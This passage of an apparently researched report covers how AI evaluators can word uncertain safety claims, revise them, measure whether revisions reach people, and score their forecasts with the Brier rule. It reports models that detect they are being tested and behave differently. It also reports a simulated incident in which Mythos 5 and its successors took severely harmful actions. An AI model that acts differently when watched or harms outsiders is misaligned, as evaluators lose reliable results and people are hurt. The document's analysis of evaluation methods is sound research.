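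Other results are less worrying. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research in which the effect of test awareness varied in size and direction between models, and a study in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested barely changed some open models' answers. It also cites evidence that models may behave more safely because of what they learned about evaluations during training. If so, an evaluator that publishes its tests in detail could change the results of later tests. Economic statisticians don't have this problem when they publish how they measure unemployment.

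In September, Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. But the newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. They might behave better or worse on the real internet, and Anthropic was cautious about generalising from the result. Anthropic also searched Mythos 5's training for the origin of its biased reasoning and found no single root cause.

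The experiments found that honest hedging helped mostly after bad news. An evaluator that is never proved wrong faces no penalty for overconfidence, so this advantage may never appear, and institutions will have less incentive to hedge than the experiments suggest. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) argues that once researchers have documented a difference between behaviour in tests and in use, safety claims must be narrower. "The model attacked outsiders in 30% of our simulations" remains true whether or not researchers later discover that the model had detected the test, but "The model is safer than its predecessor" may not.

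#### Short lives, hostile readers and politics

A vaccine stays in use for years, but Anthropic was already testing Mythos 5.1 when it published its revised account of Mythos 5, three months after that model's release. Fewer people will read a revision about a model they no longer use, so the original claim may stay in circulation longer, though it may do less damage unless people apply it to the next model. De Freitas (2025), in *Don't Let an AI Failure Harm Your Brand*, reports that one AI system's failure makes people trust other AI systems less, and that they put more blame on companies that overstate what their AI can do. It would help if institutions named the exact version in every assessment and stated whether a new result revises the old one or concerns a different model.

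Attackers can use what AI institutions disclose, a problem health agencies don't face when they report on a virus. An evaluator that writes "our monitoring does not cover requests in this format" has told attackers what format to use. AI institutions will therefore have to be vague more often than statistics offices, and in the experiments the vague wording was the one that reduced trust. The experiments did not test whether it helps for the speaker to explain why they can't be precise. Such an explanation might reduce the loss of trust, or it might sound like an excuse.

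Evaluators may also lose some trust by disclosing that they used AI, even when they could not have done the work without it. METR and Anthropic both used AI to read more records than people could, and an honest evaluator has to disclose that. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed using AI were trusted less. Some of that loss may be warranted for evaluators, since METR said its AI tools were often unreliable.

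Party politics could affect AI less than it affected COVID-19, at least for now. On Walter and colleagues' scale, liberals and conservatives differed by only 0.28 points over AI scientists, compared with 0.85 over scientists in general in 2025 and 1.32 over climate scientists in 2023. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) also found that AI was not polarised, although the parties differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind.

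Opinions of the regulator have been less stable. Pew Research Center found that between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI fell from 70% to 61%, while the share of Democrats rose from 54% to 74%. Because these shifts partly cancelled out, the national figure rose by only five points, so a study of a reversed order should report each party separately. In the migration experiment, however, a numerical range affected opponents of immigration no differently from anyone else. Party may likewise affect how much people trust an evaluator to begin with more than it affects how they respond to a range.

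### Limits of the original experiments

Even for vaccines, the experiments don't closely match real life. Most paid participants to read invented announcements, and none of the participants had lost a job or a customer by following the advice. Participants also usually read one announcement and one revision, while an AI evaluator might publish twenty in a year. A second admission of a miscount could do more damage than the first because it suggests a pattern, or less because readers have come to expect such admissions.

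Researchers usually measured trust within minutes, which can favour the wrong behaviour. Fuoli et al. found that a company's denial restored trust in its integrity and benevolence better than an apology did, even when the evidence against the company was strong. They describe this as a short-term effect. An institution that judged its announcements only by a same-day survey could conclude that denial works better than apology.

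Another limit is that most participants were American, British or from elsewhere in Europe. Southeast Asians are the most likely to trust their own governments to regulate AI, while North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A regulator in Singapore should therefore be more cautious than one in London about applying the results on official mistakes.

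### Which findings are likely to carry over

The ratings below are judgements, since nobody has repeated these studies with AI evaluators. They concern the direction of each effect, which is more likely to carry over than its exact size.

| Finding | Will it carry over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical range costs its source little trust, and a vague sentence costs more | Likely | It held for several subjects and in 12 countries. Evaluators will sometimes have no range they can defend or publish |
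| Admitting that the evidence is weak lowers trust in the claim | Likely | The reaction is sensible whatever the subject |
| A confident claim that proves wrong costs more trust than a cautious one | Likely | It appeared with vaccines, witnesses and automated advisers. It requires that readers learn of the error |
| People go on relying on a withdrawn claim | Likely | It appears even with invented events that people have no stake in, though estimates of its size differ widely |
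| Forewarning removes the harm done by changing advice | Uncertain | One experiment tested it, on familiar health authorities, with a message from researchers |
| Admitting a mistake costs less trust than denying it | Uncertain | Results depend on the accusation and on whether proof comes out later |
| Scientists do not penalise colleagues who report their own errors | Uncertain | AI specialists are similar readers, but some work for the companies concerned or their competitors |
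| False alarms make people respond less to later warnings | Uncertain | The tornado studies conflict, and an AI warning usually names a company |
| A short pause does little lasting damage to confidence | Unlikely, if the regulator withholds its reasons | Vaccine regulators published the danger and their conclusions. The Commerce Department did not publish its evaluation of Fable 5 |

The rows rated likely concern how people treat evidence, while those rated uncertain depend more on who is speaking. An evaluator can therefore start giving ranges and saying when evidence is weak, but it should test forewarnings and particular forms of apology before adopting them.

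### Testing wording during a real incident

The simplest test is a survey experiment during an incident. The evaluator drafts two true versions of the same statement, such as "between three and eight companies" and "we have confirmed three companies, and the true number could be more than twice that". A survey firm shows each participant one version at random, then asks what they think happened, what they would do, and how competent and honest they think the evaluator is. Both versions must contain the same safety advice, and everyone should see the full published statement at the end.

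For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed per version is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d².

With d = 0.2, this gives 392. Halving the effect to 0.1 quadruples the number to about 1,570, so an institution should decide beforehand on the smallest effect that would change what it writes.

Testing whether the wording affects Democrats and Republicans differently requires more people, because comparing two differences doubles the variance. Each of the four groups needs about 784 people, or about 3,140 in all. A survey of 784 people is too small to rule out a party difference, even if it finds the same effect in both parties.

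The researchers should survey the same people again after the evaluator publishes a revision, and once more a month later. If only 60% answer the last survey, they need to start with about 650 people per version to finish with 390. They will also need ethical approval, a contract with the survey firm and a written analysis plan before the incident, because they can't arrange these on the day it happens.

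There are too few officials and engineers to fill groups of this size. Researchers could instead show each person both wordings, attached to different invented incidents and in random order. If a person's two ratings have a correlation of 0.5, about 196 people in total are enough to detect an effect of 0.2, instead of 784. But people who see both versions may guess what the researchers are comparing. It may be more useful to ask the few ministers and executives who will make the decision to explain the statement in their own words.

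Evaluators should compare wordings by how well they help readers tell right claims from wrong ones, which is a better measure of warranted trust than the overall level of trust. Over several incidents, they can record how much readers trusted each claim and later compare the ratings for claims that held up with the ratings for those that didn't. Suppose that with wording A, readers' trust averages 5.0 out of 7 for claims that proved right and 4.8 for claims that proved wrong, while with wording B the averages are 4.8 and 3.9. Readers trust A more, but B is better because their trust differs by 0.9 points between right and wrong claims, compared with 0.2 for A.

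### Measuring how far a revision travels

In an experiment, everyone who reads the first claim also reads the revision, but in practice many people never see it. An institution should therefore measure what share of the people who saw the first claim also saw the revision.

Suppose an evaluator has raised its count of affected companies from three to five. A week later, a survey asks 1,000 people whether they had heard about the incident before the revision and how many companies it affected. If 400 had heard and 100 of those answer "five", the revision appears to have reached 25% of them, with a margin of error of about four points. Some people will have guessed, so the list of answers should include a number nobody published, such as "six". If 5% choose "six", perhaps another 5% guessed "five", and the revision actually reached nearer 20%.

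The evaluator can also list the news articles that carried the first figure and count how many have been updated. It can check everyone who has to act on the information, rather than a sample. If it sent advice to 300 clinics, it can ask each one to confirm that it has received the revision and phone those that don't reply.

These figures may show that wording is a smaller problem than reach. If a notice reaches only 25% of its audience and corrects the beliefs of 80% of those who see it, it corrects 20% of the audience. Perfect wording would raise that to 25%, while doubling the reach with the same wording would raise it to 40%.

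### Keeping score in public

To show how much trust it deserves, an evaluator can keep a public log of its probability statements and score them by the Brier rule, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For each claim, take the stated probability p, subtract 1 if the claim proved true or 0 if it proved false, and square the result. The Brier score is the average over all claims:

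B = (1/N) Σ (p − o)²,

where N is the number of claims and o is 1 or 0. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose an evaluator makes ten claims with 80% confidence. Each true claim adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 to the total squared error, and each false claim adds (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

| Claims that prove true | Sum | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Eight of ten | 8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64 = 1.6 | 0.16 |
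| Five of ten | 5 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.64 = 3.4 | 0.34 |

With five true claims, the evaluator has done worse than if it had said 50% every time.

Evaluators get the best expected score under this rule by reporting what they believe. Lower scores are better, and an evaluator that correctly believes a claim is 80% likely can expect 0.16 if it reports 80%, 0.20 if it exaggerates to 100%, and 0.25 if it hedges to 50%.

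Ten claims are enough to reveal only large calibration errors. If a perfectly calibrated evaluator makes ten independent claims with 80% confidence, five or fewer will prove true about 3% of the time, and six or fewer about 12% of the time. With 100 such claims, between 72 and 88 will usually prove true. One incident might produce a dozen claims, but they may all fail together if they rest on the same faulty logs. The evaluator will therefore need many incidents or will have to log forecasts about routine tests as well.

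An evaluator could also improve its score by choosing easy claims. Ten safe predictions at 99% that all come true score 0.0001. The log should therefore include every probability the evaluator publishes, and the fairest comparison is with outsiders who forecast the same events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year panel that collects AI forecasts from experts, the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records). An outside commentator found an error in how the institute had framed a survey question, and the institute revised its report and announcement. Outsiders can also find errors in an evaluator's log if they can see it.

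Each entry needs a date, a rule for deciding the answer, and preferably a judge other than the evaluator. A judge can score a prediction such as "By 1 September the developer's logs will show more than five affected companies", but may never be able to score a claim such as "The agent understood that its target was real". The evaluator should keep unresolved claims in the log, mark them as such, and publish how many there are. Otherwise it could protect its score by making its boldest claims about things nobody can check.
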